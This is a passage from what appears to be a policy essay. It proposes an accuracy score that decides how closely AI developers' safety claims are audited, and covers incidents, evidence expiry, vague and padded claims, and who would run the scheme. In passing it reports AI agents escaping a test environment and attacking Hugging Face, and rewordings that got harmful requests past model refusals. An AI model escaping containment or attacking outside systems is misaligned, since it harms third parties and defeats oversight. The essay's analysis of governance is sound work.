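| 65% to 74% | Also interviews and internal records on the kinds of claim that failed |
| Below 65% | An audit one assurance level higher |

A developer with fewer than 20 checks goes in the second row regardless of its score, so newcomers get extra random checks. These also build their records faster.

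Alder had all 20 of its checked claims upheld, so it scores 93% and gets only the minimum scrutiny. Birch had 14 of 20 upheld and scores 73%. An average developer would do as badly as Birch about a fifth of the time, so a few interviews are a better response than a full audit. The higher assurance level requires much stronger evidence, such as 16 failures in 40 checks.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 would cost at least $400,000. That is a small sum for a company that spends $100 million or more a year on training models, so the cost alone may not deter false claims. A release delay could matter more to the developer, but only a regulator with the necessary legal power could impose one.

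The table also has a gap for scores below 65%. Such a score should move a leading company from its usual level 2 audit to level 3, which may not exist yet. Level 2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which is the wrong assumption about a developer caught hiding results. As a stopgap, the checker could borrow parts of level 3, such as the right to examine any area of concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company. It acknowledges that they may find and disclose improprieties, but regards this as a risk developers largely have to accept.

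Among published proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set scrutiny mainly by a developer's size, while ARI would set it mainly by a fixed schedule. The score could supplement either approach, for instance as a basis for choosing which claims or developers to review again between scheduled checks.

### Incidents and corrections

Promptly reported incidents do not lower a developer's score. If such an incident disproves a claim in the system card, the checker marks the claim as corrected and leaves it out of the count. The same rule covers errors in a card that the developer finds and corrects itself. The checker also uses incident reports to decide what to test next. If agents escaped through a flaw in a test environment, for example, the checker would retest that environment.

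A concealed incident counts as 20 wrong claims. If a developer with 38 of 40 claims upheld concealed one incident, its record would become 38 of 60 and its score would fall from 92% to 66%, almost as low as the score of a developer with 24 of 40 upheld.

A developer might report the same kind of incident every few months and never fix the cause. To prevent this, the checker can treat the promised fix as a new claim. If the developer announces that it now monitors every test and an auditor finds an unmonitored one, the announcement counts like any other failed claim.

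The deadline for a prompt report has to run from a clear moment. OpenAI announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face one day after tracing it, but some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. If the deadline ran only from when leaders found out, companies would have a reason to keep them uninformed. It would be better to run it from when any employee recognises the incident, though that moment is harder to prove.

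The score alone can't make it worthwhile for a developer to disclose an incident. Publicity and lawsuits over the incident may cost the developer millions of dollars, and if concealed incidents are rarely discovered, the penalty for hiding one has to be many times larger than that. More frequent audits would cost the developer far too little.

Confidential reporting would make disclosure less damaging to developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report incidents and near misses to the government, independent experts and one another. Developers would receive others' reports only if they contributed their own, which would give each a reason to join. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to the government. A regulator could score developers using reports that name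 them, while rivals saw versions with the names removed.

A court can order an evaluator to hand over confidential documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators notify the developer of such an order where the law allows it, and ask the court to protect sensitive information. Confidentiality would also mean the public learns less about each developer, so the regulator would have to publish at least the scores.

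### Letting old evidence expire

Suppose each check counts fully in its first year, half in its second, and not at all after that. A developer had 24 of 40 claims upheld last year, for a score of 64%. It then replaces its testing team and has 38 of 40 upheld this year. Last year's checks now count as 12 upheld out of 20, so the new score is (12 + 38 + 8) / (20 + 40 + 10), or 83%. A second year with 38 of 40 upheld would raise the score to 93%.

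A developer that reforms can therefore escape closer scrutiny within a year or two, which gives developers a reason to reform. A good record fades equally fast, so if the two years came in the opposite order, the developer's score would fall from 92% to 73%.

Findings about a particular model should lapse as soon as the model changes in a way that matters. But an old finding can still count toward the developer's score, because it remains evidence that the developer's claim was true at the time.

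Deciding which changes to a model matter is the hard part. The FRONTIER Act would leave the details to regulations but gives examples, such as adding a feature or letting customers retrain the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose or retest after a change in the model's abilities, a measurable shift in its behaviour, or the replacement of a component such as a filter. The shift in behaviour is the most useful trigger for outsiders because they can look for it by sending the model the same prompts every week.

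### Vague, missing and easy claims

Birch could improve its score without improving its models or its honesty, most simply by writing claims that nobody can test. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, describes a real example from the launch of Gemini Flash 2.0. In its blog post, Google said that an internal committee had reviewed the model's risks, but gave no findings and named no tests. A checker with access to internal records could confirm that the committee had met, but this would tell customers nothing about the model's safety.

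If Birch left out its six false claims or made them too vague to test, only the 14 that hold up would count, and its score would rise from 73% to 92%, almost as high as Alder's.

The remedy is a list of claims that every developer must make about a model of a given capability. The list could include results on certain tests, which safeguards were on during them, and whether staff monitored the model throughout. If a claim is missing or too vague to test, the checker grades it as wrong, much as bank supervisors count a day without figures as a breach. Under this rule, Birch's score stays at 73%.

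*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes scoring how completely developers report their evaluations, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. Birch could fill in every line of a required list with the results of weak tests. The checker should therefore grade only whether claims are true, and give no credit for the length of the card.

Omissions are hardest to spot when they concern models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these models leave none of the many traces that public models do, such as complaints from users and tests by researchers. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. California's law requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. To check whether a summary omits a model,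 an auditor would need records of how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect full records of this kind only at the higher assurance levels.

Comparing documents may reveal other omissions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure is harder to keep up if a model's card, usage policy and licence must agree. For instance, a usage policy that forbids medical advice might reveal a weakness that the card leaves out.

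Birch could also pad its card with easy claims. Suppose it adds 60 trivial ones, all true, to the 20 that matter. A lottery over all 80 would pick about 15 trivial claims and five important ones, of which three or four would hold up. Birch's score would be about 88%. The checker can prevent this by drawing only from the required claims, or by drawing a fixed number from each group.

Even the required tests may become too easy if developers know the questions. In Moshood and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in their original wording. All 19 confirmed failures came from rewordings of requests that the models had first refused. A checker should keep some of its questions private, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on them.

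Keeping test questions private is probably not a complete solution. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers compete for customers partly through their test scores. When the evaluator withheld the questions and their weighting, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most tests but widened on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, since the result depends on simple assumptions about how companies invest. Still, the result suggests that a checker should compare private test results with what users later experience.

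None of these remedies requires a developer to promise adequate safeguards. If Birch truthfully reports that its filter stops only half of dangerous requests, the claim holds up and Birch's score improves. ARI would therefore let private verifiers help check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but have only the government judge whether the framework is good enough. The accuracy score doesn't measure whether a framework is good enough, so someone still has to set minimum standards for safeguards.

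### Regulators, evaluators and customers

A regulator could run the whole scheme if the law let it require every developer to make the listed claims, demand internal records and punish concealment. It could also see incident reports that the public can't. But its scores would have legal consequences, so developers would contest more grades, and each dispute would take staff away from testing.

An independent evaluator could start sooner with the claims it can test from outside. It would use the scores mainly to divide its staff between developers. It could not compel developers to cooperate, but it could publicly name those that refused access. Even outside tests carry some risk. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict performance testing or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. They propose legal protection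 for testing in the public interest. Brundage and colleagues note that developers could offer much of this protection immediately by promising not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith.

A large customer, such as a hospital group, has a different kind of power because it can buy from another developer. Its contract could require an audit at a given assurance level, notice of incidents and a warning before the model changes. If the developer's score fell, the customer could demand more evidence or limit what it used the model for. It would care most about claims relevant to its own work, so a hospital might give little weight to a failed claim about hacking.

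Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments use their purchases in this way, with the strictest audit requirements in fields such as health and defence. But customers cannot put pressure on a developer that sells little to them or uses its best models only internally. Customers may also keep buying from a developer with a poor score if its model is much better than the alternatives.

Most customers could run only a few checks, and five checks provide little evidence about a developer's reliability. Eight customers that each tested five different claims could pool their results into a record of 40 checks, if they all chose the claims at random and graded them in the same way.
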